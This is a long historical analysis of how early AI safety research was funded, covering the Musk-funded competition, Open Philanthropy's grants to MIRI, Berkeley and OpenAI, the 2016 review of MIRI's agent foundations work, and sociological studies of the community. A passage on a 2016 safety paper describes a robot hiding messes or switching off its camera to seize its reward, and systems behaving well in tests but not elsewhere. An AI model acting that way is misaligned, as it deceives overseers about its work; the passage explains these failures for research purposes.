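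Open Philanthropy became involved before it had promised any money. Its staff hoped the institute would give them more say in the process because they were possible funders. Howie Lempel, who ran Open Philanthropy's work on global catastrophic risks, read the first-round applications with Amodei's help and concluded that $6 million would not cover all the good ones. Around May, he and his colleagues told the institute to expect at least $1 million. They attended the panel's meeting in June and decided to give $1,186,000.

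Musk's conditions made Open Philanthropy's extra money more useful than its size suggests. He would pay exactly $2 million a year for three years, so if every winner had wanted a two-year project, the last $2 million would have gone unspent. Open Philanthropy's money could cover shorter projects, and Lempel helped rework the budgets of about ten others, spreading some over a longer period.

According to Open Philanthropy, about eight of the 37 projects were below the funding line when it decided to contribute. Amodei had also pressed for 11 proposals to reach the second round. Ten did, probably because of him, and four of those won awards. Open Philanthropy didn't report whether these four were among the eight. Its involvement therefore probably decided eight to 12 awards, or 22% to 32% of the total. These figures may be too high, since the panel might have kept some of the eight by trimming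 other grants.

The competition would have gone ahead without Open Philanthropy, whose staff admitted that their effect on the wider field was probably small. Musk promised more than eight times what Open Philanthropy spent on AI safety that year, and he provided five times as much for the first round. But the institute paid out only about $2.6 million in research grants during 2015, most of it first instalments, and Musk's lead didn't last. *Timeline of AI safety* lists about $6.6 million in Open Philanthropy grants for 2016, slightly more than Musk provided for the first round, and Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI was three times the full amount he had promised.

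The staff also disclosed a long list of friendships. Nick Beckstead, who took part in the decision, was a friend and former colleague of Dewey's and a trustee of CEA, which had submitted two proposals. Five applicants were or had been attached to FHI. MIRI's new director, Nate Soares, shared a house with two GiveWell analysts, Helen Toner and Ben Hoffman. (Hoffman later wrote the critique of the OpenAI grant.)

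The panel gave 27 of 37 awards to people outside the circle, so it is unlikely to have simply favoured its friends. Open Philanthropy's staff, who were hardly neutral, thought it had favoured neither mainstream academics nor the existing AI safety field, and the list of winners supports their view. The evidence fits a looser kind of influence, in which the circle helped to run the competition and did rather well from it. The gift and the competition together count as partly tied.

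### Cambridge, OpenAI and the government agencies

The Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds academic research in almost every subject, has the least connection to the circle of any donor. In late 2015 it gave Cambridge £10 million for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a larger sum than Musk's but spread over ten years. The trustees chose the centre in a competition for new research centres, which was open to proposals from British universities in any field.

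The proposal, however, came largely from people around CSER. Huw Price, the philosopher who led the proposal, had founded CSER with Tallinn and the astronomer Martin Rees. The partners included Russell's group at Berkeley and the Oxford Martin School, to which FHI belonged. The trust made its own choice, but some friends of the network had written the proposal it chose. The centre, which counts as partly tied to the network, took on a wide range of questions, including trust, autonomous weapons and the nature of intelligence as well as the long-term risks.

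The largest pledge came in December 2015, when OpenAI's founding backers promised $1 billion. They included Musk, Altman, Thiel, the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, Amazon's cloud business and the Indian technology company Infosys. Musk and Thiel had dealings with the circle, but there is no sign that Amazon or Infosys took advice from anyone at MIRI or FHI. Much less than $1 billion arrived. OpenAI later said it had received under $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from its other donors.

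The founders decided how to spend the money. Most of it paid for building AI and only a small part for AI safety work, so the pledges are a poor comparison with grants for safety research. However, concern about safety was one of the reasons Musk gave for backing the laboratory. The pledges count as partly tied.

American government agencies also began to support work on trustworthy AI. The National Science Foundation, which funds much of the country's academic research, invited proposals on systems that monitor and assess themselves. Russell had argued for including language like that of the Musk-funded competition. According to Open Philanthropy, the programme director had contacted him partly because of the Future of Life Institute's open letter. The invitation came under an existing programme, Robust Intelligence, so it may have redirected money more than added any. Because of the connection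 through Russell and the letter, this funding also counts as partly tied to the network, though only weakly.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, set up a programme on "explainable" AI, meaning systems that can show people how they reach their decisions. Open Philanthropy's staff thought the publicity around the competition might have encouraged it, but had no specific evidence. In 2017 DARPA announced another programme, Assured Autonomy, on how engineers can keep checking the safety of machines that continue learning after they are built. Both programmes addressed problems the armed forces would have had anyway, since officers need to know when they can rely on a machine. There is no evidence that the circle had a part in either, so they count as independent.

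The circle had some access to the agencies. IARPA's director, Jason Matheny, formerly of FHI, participated in a June 2016 workshop on safety and control in AI held by the White House science office and Carnegie Mellon. His presence shows that the circle took part in official discussions, but not that it directed any public money.

| Source | Dates and amount | Who chose the grantees | What it paid for | Grade |
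|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thiel | 2006 to about 2015; $1.6 million to MIRI in all | Thiel | MIRI's general costs | Tied |
| Tallinn | From 2010; $1.6 million to MIRI, $5 million to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative in 2017 | Tallinn, then the Berkeley charity | MIRI, new institutes, the Puerto Rico conference | Tied |
| Musk and the Future of Life Institute | 2015; $10 million promised | 16 reviewers, including Open Philanthropy's adviser | 37 projects, from proofs about software to weapons policy | Partly tied |
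| Leverhulme Trust | 2015; £10 million over ten years | The trustees | A Cambridge centre on AI's future | Partly tied |
| OpenAI's backers | 2015; $1 billion promised, about $135 million received | OpenAI's founders | Mostly building AI | Partly tied |
| National Science Foundation | About 2016; possibly no new money | The agency | Self-monitoring systems | Partly tied, weakly |
| DARPA | From 2016; no separate sum for safety | The agency | Explainable and dependable machines | Independent |

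### The work it bought

Thiel's money and most of Tallinn's early giving paid for more of what the Singularity Institute was already doing. The competition funded a much wider range of work. Peter Asaro, of the New School in New York, studied who should be liable when an autonomous machine causes harm. Heather Roff, at the University of Denver, worked on keeping weapons under human control, and Michael Webb, at Stanford, worked on how an economy should adjust to AI. According to the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, Dietterich planned to design programs that notice when they encounter something their makers never anticipated, and then act cautiously or ask a person for help.

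Open Philanthropy's 2017 assessment of the open competition is the best evidence that the network would not have funded some of this work. After a brief look at the six policy and strategy awards, its staff thought they would probably not have wanted to fund any of them directly. They thought nine other projects were promising enough that they might have funded them, but unlikely to have happened without the competition. Eight awards went to people in the effective altruism community, and the staff thought similar work would probably have happened anyway. If they were right, the competition added most by funding the projects furthest from the network.

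Some of the variety may have been superficial. Open Philanthropy's staff had become more concerned that applicants would describe their existing research as AI safety and carry on as before. A computer scientist who had spent years proving that programs work correctly could qualify just by introducing the same work differently. Many of the three-year projects also received an average of only about $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy expected a single graduate student to cost. Researchers are unlikely to change direction for that amount. The institute counted 43 peer-reviewed papers from the programme within a year and a half, but it's impossible to tell from the count alone how many of them its grants had inspired.

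The separate sources soon overlapped, as the funding of AI Impacts shows on a small scale. In July 2015, *New funding for AI Impacts* (Grace, 2015) reported $8,700 from FHI and $49,310 from the Future of Life Institute, which together would pay for one part-time researcher until September 2016. In December 2016 Open Philanthropy gave the project $32,000. AI Impacts had three funders in eighteen months, but Bostrom ran FHI, FHI alumni advised Open Philanthropy, and an FHI researcher had helped run the competition that funded the Future of Life Institute grant.

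Dewey moved from administering Musk's competition to leading AI grants at Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy gave the Future of Life Institute $100,000 in March 2016, according to Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute — General Support* (2016). It gave the same amount in May 2017, mainly to run another call for technical proposals, according to Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute — General Support* (2017). Beckstead investigated the second grant for Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy was also the main funder of the centre Russell opened at Berkeley in 2016. The other funders were the Leverhulme Trust and the Future of Life Institute, according to *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*.

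Outsiders also influenced the network. Russell had no post at MIRI or FHI when he won the competition's largest project award, and a year later he received more from Open Philanthropy than MIRI did. The competition introduced Open Philanthropy's staff to academics they might otherwise have met later or not at all, which made it easier to fund people outside the network afterwards. Musk's gift had more effect on the kinds of work and the grantees Open Philanthropy later chose than on its choice of cause, because Karnofsky already believed the risk was real by the time of the competition.

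Outside money widened the range of work, even though some of the same advisers helped distribute it. The method of selection probably mattered more than the donor's independence. Musk had almost as many friends in the circle as Thiel did, but his money reached Denver and Oregon because the institute held an open competition. But the evidence suggests that the network influenced which cause donors chose. DARPA, the only source here without a known tie to the network, funded research on making machines explainable and reliable. Everyone who gave money specifically because they feared losing control of a superintelligent machine had first dealt with the circle or with DeepMind's founders.

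## Whether the money favoured agent foundations research

MIRI was the network's main organisation for technical work, and from 2013 its main programme was agent foundations. If the bridging people decided what kind of research donors funded, much of the early money should have gone to that programme. Open Philanthropy should also have continued to fund it, since by 2016 its staff included two former FHI researchers and a former director of MIRI.

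### An unfinished calculation

*MIRI Technical Research Agenda* argued that people need a theory of how to design agents that reason well and behave as intended, "even in situations never envisioned by the programmers". MIRI's researchers thought somebody had to work out what good reasoning is before anyone could build such an agent. Existing theories left surprisingly simple questions open.

One of these questions is what to believe about a calculation you haven't finished, a problem researchers call logical uncertainty. Suppose a program has a millionth of a second to bet on whether a number of about 100 digits is prime, which is too little time for a proper test. Roughly one in 230 numbers of that size is prime, so the program might start at 0.43%. If it then sees that the number is odd, the chance doubles to 0.87%, because that rules out half of all numbers and hardly any primes. If the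 number isn't divisible by 3 either, the chance rises to 1.3%, and if it isn't divisible by 5, to 1.6%.

These estimates are sensible, but ordinary probability theory doesn't allow them. It assigns a probability of 100% to anything that follows logically from what you already know, and zero to anything that contradicts it. Whether the number is prime follows from the rules of arithmetic, so a perfectly consistent reasoner would be certain of the answer before doing any work. The theory works well for dice and weather, but it assumes that reasoning takes no time or effort.

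In 2016 MIRI's researchers found a partial answer, which they called logical induction. They imagined a market in which each mathematical statement has a share that pays a dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The program's probabilities are the prices. If it kept giving numbers like the one above a 5% chance of being prime, when only 1.6% of them are, a trader could get rich by selling it shares on thousands of such numbers. MIRI's researchers proved that a program can set its prices so that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum. The guarantee holds only in the long run, and their procedure is far too slow to use.

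This matters for safety because a machine might one day design a successor more capable than itself. The machine could not work out in advance everything the successor would do, so it would have to decide whether to trust a calculation it could not finish. MIRI also studied related topics, such as how an agent should make decisions when others can copy it or predict what it will do.

MIRI's director, Nate Soares, thought that engineers who lacked this kind of understanding would make early mistakes that were very hard to undo. He compared these to an early 1970s decision about how the C programming language marks the end of a piece of text, which looked trivial at the time but still causes security holes in software. He thought catastrophe was less likely than a careful team noticing that its system had the wrong goals and being unable to fix it in time.

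### A cleaning robot

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the 2016 paper by Amodei, Christiano, Olah, Steinhardt and two others, starts from existing learning systems. Its running example is a robot rewarded for cleaning.

The robot might knock over a vase because the quickest route goes through it. It might cover up a mess, or switch off its own camera so that it sees no mess. Its owner can't check everything it does, so it has to learn from a few corrections that it may throw away sweet wrappers but not phones. It should be able to experiment with new ways of mopping without ever putting a wet mop in a power socket. Habits it learned in an office might be dangerous in a factory, so it should notice when it is somewhere unfamiliar.

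Within weeks, a graduate student can train a robot in a simulated room, count the vases it breaks and test a fix. Research on logical uncertainty mostly produces theorems, and few people can tell whether a given theorem matters. *Timeline of AI safety* describes *Concrete Problems* as a landmark of 2016.

The two programmes addressed much the same danger, since a cleaning robot that stops itself from seeing messes is a small version of a machine that seizes control of its own reward. They differed over what to study first. Supporters of *Concrete Problems* expected powerful AI to grow out of existing methods, so that lessons from weak systems would carry over. MIRI's researchers suspected many of those lessons would no longer hold once a system was clever enough to behave well in tests but not elsewhere.

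### What donors paid for

MIRI had a large share of a tiny field before Open Philanthropy arrived. The best estimates are in *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), which covers what organisations spent on reducing the risk from superintelligent machines. They spent $1.75 million in 2014, almost all of it at FHI and MIRI in roughly equal amounts. In 2015 the total was $3.28 million, and MIRI still accounted for half, with spending of $1.65 million according to Open Philanthropy. In 2016 MIRI spent $1.75 million of the $6.56 million total, and its share fell to 27%. The forecast for 2017 was $10.5 million, of which MIRI would have had 19% with its budget of about $2 million.

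MIRI's main early donors were Thiel and Tallinn, and many smaller donors also supported it. In 2016 Blake Borgeson gave it $300,000. Open Philanthropy's first grant followed that summer, and MIRI (2016) announced it as the largest grant it had received to date and its second-largest single contribution. In 2017 several people who had made money from cryptocurrency also gave.

Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI, Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley and OpenAI are well documented. The award dates for 2016 and the OpenAI grant come from a list Issa Rice posted as riceissa (2017).

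| Award date | Grantee | Amount | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | MIRI | $500,000 | 1 year | $500,000 |
| August 2016 | Russell's Berkeley centre | $5,555,550 | 5 years | $1,111,110 |
| March 2017 | OpenAI | $30,000,000 | 3 years | $10,000,000 |
| October 2017 | MIRI | $3,750,000 | 3 years | $1,250,000 |
| June 2018 | MIRI (retraining programmers) | $150,000 | Not stated | – |
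| February 2019 | MIRI | $2,652,500 | 2 years | $1,326,250 |
| November 2019 | Russell's Berkeley centre | $200,000 | 2 years | $100,000 |

The 2018 grant paid for stipends so that programmers could leave their jobs and work on AI safety (Good Ventures, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*). The table leaves out $100,000 that Open Philanthropy gave to AI Impacts through MIRI, because MIRI only passed it on.

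From 2016 to 2019, Open Philanthropy awarded $7.05 million to MIRI, whose research it doubted, and $5.76 million to the Berkeley centre, the academic centre it was trying to build up. The table suggests that the centre received far more than MIRI in 2016 alone, and that OpenAI received far more than either in 2017. The centre's total passed MIRI's only in January 2021, when the centre received a renewal of almost $12 million over five years, as recorded in Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley*. By then MIRI had received a further $7.7 million.

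### MIRI's share

One compilation puts Open Philanthropy's spending on technical AI safety at $6.56 million in 2016 and $43.2 million in 2017. The 2016 figure equals the estimate of what the whole field spent that year, but this is probably not a mix-up, because the 2016 grants that riceissa files under AI risk add up to $6,551,075. That sum includes money for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, George Mason University and AI Impacts, none of which did technical safety research, so any share calculated from these figures depends on which grants one counts.

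| What is counted | Total | MIRI's part | MIRI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, all AI grants | $6.56 million | $0.5 million | 7.6% |
| 2016, MIRI and the Berkeley centre only | $6.06 million | $0.5 million | 8.3% |
| 2016, the same two grants, per year of funding | $1.61 million | $0.5 million | 31% |
| 2017, all AI grants | $43.2 million | $3.75 million | 8.7% |
| 2017, without OpenAI | $13.2 million | $3.75 million | 28% |

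The 2017 total is also somewhat uncertain. Rice's list stops in August, when the year's AI grants stood at just under $36 million, and the October grant to MIRI would bring them to $39.7 million. On that basis, MIRI received 9.4% of the money, or 39% if OpenAI is left out.

Leaving out the OpenAI grant gives a fairer picture of which research Open Philanthropy favoured. Open Philanthropy (2017) said that most of OpenAI's work was on advancing the state of the art, and that the grant was mainly for the partnership. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* put OpenAI's safety staff at the end of 2016 at the equivalent of 0.5 to 1.5 full-time people. At the paper's rough cost of $300,000 a researcher per year, that is at most $450,000 a year, compared with the grant's $10 million a year. OpenAI's safety team may have grown quickly afterwards, but counting all $30 million as support for machine-learning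 alignment would greatly exaggerate that support.

The network's favourite programme got a quarter to a third of the money that went to organisations mainly concerned with safety, which is a large share, especially for a group of seven researchers. The raw shares of 8% or 9% make its funding look very small.

### The review of 2016

Open Philanthropy found it unusually hard to judge the value of MIRI's research because few people outside MIRI worked on the same questions and could be asked about it. It asked MIRI for five of its best results from the previous 18 months, favouring work by newer staff so that it could judge what an extra employee would add. This choice also avoided older work that Christiano, one of the reviewers, had done with MIRI.

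Four of the five results were about logical uncertainty, and the fifth was about how a system can reason reliably about computations like its own. Four technical advisers (Christiano, Amodei, Olah and Steinhardt), seven computer science professors and a graduate student read the four written papers between them. The result without a paper was logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up and wanted to keep confidential. Only Christiano and Dewey reviewed it. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the programme as a whole, and the staff and advisers then met for a day to compare notes.

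The reviewers generally found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The advisers thought the papers, taken together, resembled what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. The exception was a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, which its outside reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written. MIRI had correctly predicted that reviewers would probably not be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, but the prediction would have been correct whether the research was good or bad.

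The advisers also mostly doubted that solving the problems MIRI worked on was crucial to making AI safe. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning. Open Philanthropy most wanted to prepare for that scenario, so this weakened MIRI's case.

These four advisers all co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which came out the same year, so they were judging one research programme while launching another. They could still have been right, and better-qualified people who also took the risk seriously would have been hard to find. Christiano had thought about the subject the longest and was the most favourable to MIRI. The outside academics, who had no stake in the new programme, were also unimpressed by most of the papers. But their main task was to judge how much progress MIRI had made, and the verdict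 on whether the research was relevant came largely from the advisers.

MIRI could have used far more money than it got. Soares said that with $3 million to $4 million a year and two years of reserves, he would stop spending extra time on fundraising. A grant of about $1.5 million a year for two years would have let MIRI hire another four to six full-time researchers. Open Philanthropy gave $500,000 for one year, a sixth of that total, and said it chose the amount to signal its attitude accurately. It thought a case could be made for any amount from nothing to $1.5 million a year.

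Open Philanthropy's reasons for funding MIRI had little to do with the papers it reviewed. It thought its assessment might be wrong, wanted more people and more varied thinking in the field, and hoped for better results from MIRI's new work on machine learning. Its advisers and decision-makers also agreed that MIRI had earned some support for describing the alignment problem in depth as early as 2001. Part of the grant paid MIRI for the time its senior staff had spent on the review.

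Open Philanthropy also thought that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had made many AI researchers more dismissive of the problem, or afraid to work on it in case others associated them with MIRI. If so, MIRI had helped create the shortage of other researchers that made it look worth funding.

Open Philanthropy based its grant to Russell on his seniority, his reputation in the field and the value of an academic home for AI safety, and described no paper-by-paper review comparable to MIRI's. It knew of no other senior mainstream academic as focused on the risks that worried it most. It estimated a 50% chance that within two years his centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation. The centre's planned topics included inverse reinforcement learning, or working out what people want from how they behave. A funder that merely favoured its friends is unlikely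 to have examined MIRI so much more closely than Russell.

### What changed in 2017

In 2016 Open Philanthropy warned that it was unlikely to keep renewing its support after two or three years unless it saw a stronger case for MIRI's research. Fourteen months later it committed $3.75 million to MIRI over three years. It now aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget, which implies that it expected MIRI to spend about $2.5 million a year.

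One of Open Philanthropy's two main reasons was a very positive review of logical induction, the one result that had gone without an outside review in 2016. The reviewer was a machine-learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in AI safety, and Open Philanthropy had not found anyone else with comparable qualifications who was as excited about MIRI's work. It still described itself as sceptical, because most of its advisers hadn't changed their minds, but it now saw a much stronger case that the research had a real chance of being extremely valuable.

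The second was that it had made several more AI grants since 2016, so a large grant to MIRI would no longer look like an endorsement of MIRI's approach above all others.

One enthusiastic expert among a dozen doubtful ones would not persuade most public funders, but could be enough under hits-based giving, a method available to any unusual group with a champion. However, Open Philanthropy said that it would not generally give a comparable grant to a laboratory because of one such review, and that this review counted for so much because of what it already thought of MIRI's judgement, values and history. Those opinions came from years of conversation, so personal acquaintance probably affected how much the review helped MIRI.

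In 2019 Open Philanthropy again changed how it decided the size of its grant to MIRI. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the pros and cons were much as before, but the "committee for effective altruism support" set the amount by pooling its members' judgements. MIRI was now getting money through a channel for supporting the effective altruist community, as well as for any value in its mathematical research.

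### Dewey's doubts

In 2017 Dewey set out his personal view of MIRI's programme at length. He agreed with much of MIRI's reasoning, including its claims that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfactory and that some design mistakes in a powerful AI would be catastrophic. But he doubted that the programme would help prevent such mistakes.

He knew of no case in which a complete mathematical description of ideal reasoning had helped anyone fix or design a real AI system. Such descriptions had existed for years, and modern neural networks had developed largely without them. If the approach were going to work on advanced machines that resembled current ones, he would have expected it to be somewhat useful already.

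He was also struck by how few AI researchers had taken it up, even among those who cared about alignment. He had talked to his technical advisers in enough depth to think that their doubts came from their knowledge of the subject. But he gave some weight to the argument that academics ignore MIRI because it is outside their world and writes strangely. He believed that MIRI's work on decision theory was an important step forward in philosophy, and philosophers had mostly ignored that too.

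The alternatives looked better to him. He was particularly hopeful about training systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, an idea he took largely from Christiano. Even with only a rough understanding of people, such a system would know that they don't want to be killed or manipulated, and it could ask them about the rest.

Dewey estimated that MIRI's programme had about a 20% chance of significantly helping people build safe AI if it matured and researchers did little other alignment work. He cut this to about 10% after allowing for alternative approaches. He admitted that his arguments were loose and said that colleagues and advisers had disagreed with parts of them. One reader suggested that Christiano's ideas might look more promising than MIRI's only because far fewer people had criticised them yet.

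Dewey still wanted somebody to do the work. Few other funders would pay for it, and MIRI could use more money immediately, whereas most other technical work also needed a lot of Open Philanthropy's staff time. MIRI's size seemed to him about right, and he was ambivalent about paying for it to grow, though Open Philanthropy did so in October.

His trust in MIRI's staff raised his estimate considerably. He called them thoughtful and "aligned with our values", and considered their belief in their research an extremely important point in its favour. He thought it would be a mistake to give only a 1% chance that they were closer to the truth than he was. Few academics would have received that trust from a grantmaker who remained unconvinced after studying their work for 100 hours.

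### Which way the money leaned

MIRI's share of the field's spending fell because other groups grew. Its own spending rose every year from 2014 to 2016, and Open Philanthropy then helped it grow too. The falling share could also fit a history in which funding was biased towards MIRI until about 2015, when a much larger funder corrected it, but the dates fit less well. Before Open Philanthropy made its first grants to MIRI and Russell's centre in August 2016, the 2015 competition, which Musk mostly paid for, had already spread money across many universities, and DeepMind was hiring safety researchers.

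It isn't clear that there was much bias to correct. In 2014, donors who wanted to fund technical work on aligning superintelligent machines had almost no option besides MIRI. MIRI had done full-time technical research only since 2013. Much of what Thiel and Tallinn gave before then paid for the Singularity Summit, courses and general running costs, so their early gifts are poor evidence of a preference for agent foundations. Donors probably spent no more than $2 million on the programme up to the end of 2014.

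Another possibility is that MIRI influenced the field's ideas but not its budgets. Open Philanthropy credited MIRI with publicising and sharpening the alignment problem, which Russell made central to his work. His centre also took up MIRI's question of how to build a machine that lets people correct its mistakes. But few researchers outside MIRI worked on logical uncertainty and decision theory, the core topics of agent foundations.

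MIRI's share of Open Philanthropy's AI money, 8% or 9%, and the severity of the review are evidence against bias. That evidence is weaker if OpenAI is excluded from the total, and weaker still because MIRI received so much money after a review that found its research neither impressive nor especially relevant. Open Philanthropy also gave $1,339,000 in 2016 to the Center for Applied Rationality, which MIRI had helped to start. Rice lists those grants under "rationality improvement", and they came to more than two and a half times MIRI's own grant that year.

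Open Philanthropy probably favoured MIRI because it respected MIRI's past and trusted its people, even though it preferred a different kind of research. A funder with no history with MIRI might have agreed with the reviewers and given nothing, because it would have felt no need to reward MIRI's early work and would have given less weight to the staff's confidence in themselves.

The prediction at the start of this section also wrongly assumes that the network agreed on which research to fund. Christiano knew all sides better than almost anyone through his ties to MIRI, Open Philanthropy and OpenAI, and he favoured machine-learning alignment. So did Amodei, whose other ties to the funder were closer still. If a few well-connected people influenced the choice of research, they mostly steered it away from agent foundations, and the evidence for their influence is at least as good as the evidence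 for MIRI's. But their advice agreed with what most of the outside reviewers thought of MIRI's papers, so it is hard to say how much they shaped the funder's preference.

### MIRI gives up its programme

In 2024 MIRI moved its main effort from technical research to policy and communications. Its leaders had concluded that alignment research, including their own, was very unlikely to succeed before someone built a superintelligent machine, and that governments would have to stop companies from building one.

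In 2024 MIRI partly agreed with what the reviewers had said eight years earlier, since both thought progress had been slow. That doesn't settle whether the research was relevant. MIRI's leaders never accepted that training systems on human approval would be enough, and they thought the other programmes were failing too. Open Philanthropy's advisers had warned that agent foundations would be little use if powerful AI came soon and grew out of deep learning. By 2024 the leading AI systems were all built with deep learning, and MIRI no longer thought it had time to work out the theory.

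## What sociologists and network analysts have found

Dewey gave weight to the MIRI staff's belief in their own research, which a typical academic reviewer would ignore. Sociologists study such differences between groups, and several have written about AI safety or effective altruism. Their work is a useful outside check, because most of the evidence on how closed the community was comes from people who gave the money, received it or resented not getting it.

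### An epistemic culture

An epistemic culture is the set of shared practices by which a community decides what counts as knowledge. The sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina made the term well known in a 1999 book that compared particle physicists with molecular biologists. The physicists worked in very large teams and spent much of their time studying their own detector's errors, because they couldn't trust a signal until they knew what the machine might record by mistake. The biologists mostly worked at their own benches. When a procedure failed, they tended to vary it until it worked, often without finding out why it had failed. Both groups did good science, but they differed on when a result was finished.

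Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton applied the idea to AI safety. According to Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, they argue that the overlapping communities around effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into one "AI safety epistemic community". They examined four places where its members recruit newcomers and produce knowledge, with each activity strengthening the other: career advice and web forums, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

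The circle's early history includes examples of these practices. MacAskill and another Oxford student, Ben Todd, started the career-advice service 80,000 Hours in 2011, and AI and other existential risks have consistently topped its list of the world's most pressing problems since 2016. Open Philanthropy also made AI a priority in 2016, partly because of a forecast by Karnofsky and a few close advisers. The community published many of its research papers directly on its own websites, where the readers best able to judge them were other members.

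In 2011, FHI held a writing contest called "Crucial Considerations". According to Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’*, Nick Beckstead won with an extract from his unfinished doctoral thesis on existential risk. Beckstead later worked at FHI and then at Open Philanthropy, where he helped decide grants. Through the contest, FHI found a philosopher at an American university who already shared its concerns. Its staff presumably judged the essays by their own standards.

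Other fields have forums, career advisers and prizes too. Economists circulate unpublished papers for years and hire one another's students. Ahmed and colleagues' case is stronger when it rests on the combination of these things, since a student can get career advice, research to read and a first prize from the same few hundred people. But they deliberately studied one community in depth and left out its rivals, so their study can't show whether AI safety is more closed than other young fields. They also focus mainly on how the community came to influence public debate, which they date to 2022, rather than on who got grants in 2016. The group had a second study under way, on how alignment researchers work, which sounds closer to what Knorr Cetina did.

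### Outsiders who trust their own numbers

Interviews give a better idea of how effective altruists decide what to believe. *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025) combines three research projects on causes the movement supports: tropical diseases, meat grown from cells, and AI safety. For the AI strand, Apolline Taillandier interviewed 46 people in effective altruism, existential risk studies and transhumanism between 2016 and 2021, in the San Francisco Bay Area, Oxford, Cambridge and London. She added 15 more interviews on AI safety for the joint paper. She is not entirely an outsider either, since she works at the Leverhulme Centre in Cambridge, which people around CSER had proposed.

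The three scholars argue that effective altruists claim scientific expertise to justify their giving, and often to challenge the experts already in a field. Their clearest example is about disease. Campaigners coined the label "neglected tropical diseases" in the early 2000s to attract money for illnesses such as leprosy, which got far less attention than HIV/AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. In 2015 Max Dalton, who later ran CEA, worked out what an extra dollar would achieve in research on neglected diseases. He had studied philosophy, politics and economics and had never worked on tropical diseases. He included HIV/AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria because they were also neglected by his criteria.

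One interviewee said of the movement's main advocates for different causes that "none of them have had an academic or professional background in these areas", but thought they had largely made up for it. Another said very large expected values were "kind of like magic numbers".

Karnofsky showed a similar confidence when he decided no academic field had the relevant expertise on AI risk. The disease example suggests he didn't learn this confidence from MIRI. GiveWell's founders came from finance and had judged health charities for years before Open Philanthropy looked into AI, so they were already in the habit of reading the evidence and then overruling specialists. If so, the funder and the AI safety circle shared a way of thinking before the circle had persuaded the funder of anything, which probably helped the circle get a hearing.

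One weakness of Taillandier's interviews is that she began them in 2016, after Open Philanthropy had chosen AI. People tend to give neater reasons for a decision once it has worked out.

### One culture or two

Campos and Schiff repeat a harsher description of AI safety as a "near-monoculture", a phrase from a 2023 article by Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson. They think the rationalists' influence is partly responsible for this. Their chapter is a history based on published sources, with no survey, interviews or count of members, so it explains why critics make the charge but doesn't test whether it is true.

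Some surveys suggest that effective altruists tend to have similar backgrounds. Taillandier and colleagues cite surveys, including one from 2019, in which effective altruists were mostly white men aged 25 to 34, not religious and left of centre. Over 90% had a degree, and 46% were vegan. But these surveys covered the whole movement, including people who cared mainly about malaria or chicken welfare, and people with the same background can disagree about which research to fund.

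Campos and Schiff themselves describe 2015 and 2016 as a shift of power, which doesn't fit the word "monoculture" very well. The shift began when Musk and the founders of OpenAI brought in far more money than MIRI and its friends had ever had. Influence then passed from the group around MIRI to effective altruists, above all Karnofsky, Amodei and Christiano. The newcomers thought making AI safe would be less difficult, and they expected AI to improve gradually rather than in one sudden leap.

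Researchers in machine-learning alignment and agent foundations had much the same disagreement. Open Philanthropy's largest early grants, to OpenAI and to Russell's centre at Berkeley, fit the newcomers' view.

"Newcomers" is a loose description, since Christiano and Karnofsky had both dealt with MIRI's staff for years. Campos and Schiff acknowledge that prominent members of the older group joined the new organisations and sometimes led them. The shift looks more like a change of majority among people who already knew one another than the arrival of a rival community. They all agreed that losing control of AI was a serious danger, a view most AI researchers did not hold in 2015.

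Taillandier and two colleagues also found a split, but a different one. Some effective altruists hope for sudden technological breakthroughs and want to spread money among many independent projects. Others expect steady progress and want experts to manage the giving. The scholars think these ideals are partly incompatible and lead to different investments, and they see the long debate over whether to prioritize poverty or AI as a sign of this conflict. If they are right, advisers from the same movement could give a donor opposite advice.

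Campos and Schiff compare AI safety to a world in which environmental campaigners and oil executives were close friends. They suggest that such friendships may stop funders from paying for work that AI companies would see as hostile, though they describe this conflict of interest as a potential one and give no example of a grant that a friendship blocked. The same connections also helped get the heads of the leading AI companies to sign a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction. Campos and Schiff add that a movement with a few rich donors is vulnerable if one of them fails.

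### Whether AI was there from the start

Gleiberman, a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp when she wrote the paper, argues that the founders of effective altruism were interested in AI and existential risk from the beginning. She rejects the common story that effective altruists began with malaria nets and drifted into AI after 2015. In her account, the founders talked about poverty to the public and new recruits, and about the far future among themselves.

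She spent four years reading the community's online discussions without taking part. Her analysis uses 4,836 texts, of which 1,197 come from three forums: the Effective Altruism Forum, LessWrong and Felicifia, a defunct site for utilitarians. The rest include blogs, tax forms, job pages and talks from more than 233 organisations. She also used old versions of websites to recover deleted pages and track people's moves between organisations.

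The early dates are her most useful contribution:

- Toby Ord was working with Bostrom by 2004, and he was a researcher at FHI in 2007 when he thought of Giving What We Can, a group whose members pledge a tenth of their income to fight poverty. Bostrom helped to design its first logo.
- Jason Matheny introduced Ord to the health statistics that let donors compare charities. In 2006 Matheny was already arguing that reducing existential risk was the cheapest way to save lives.
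- In 2007 Carl Shulman posted an agenda on Felicifia that Gleiberman considers almost identical to what longtermists want today.
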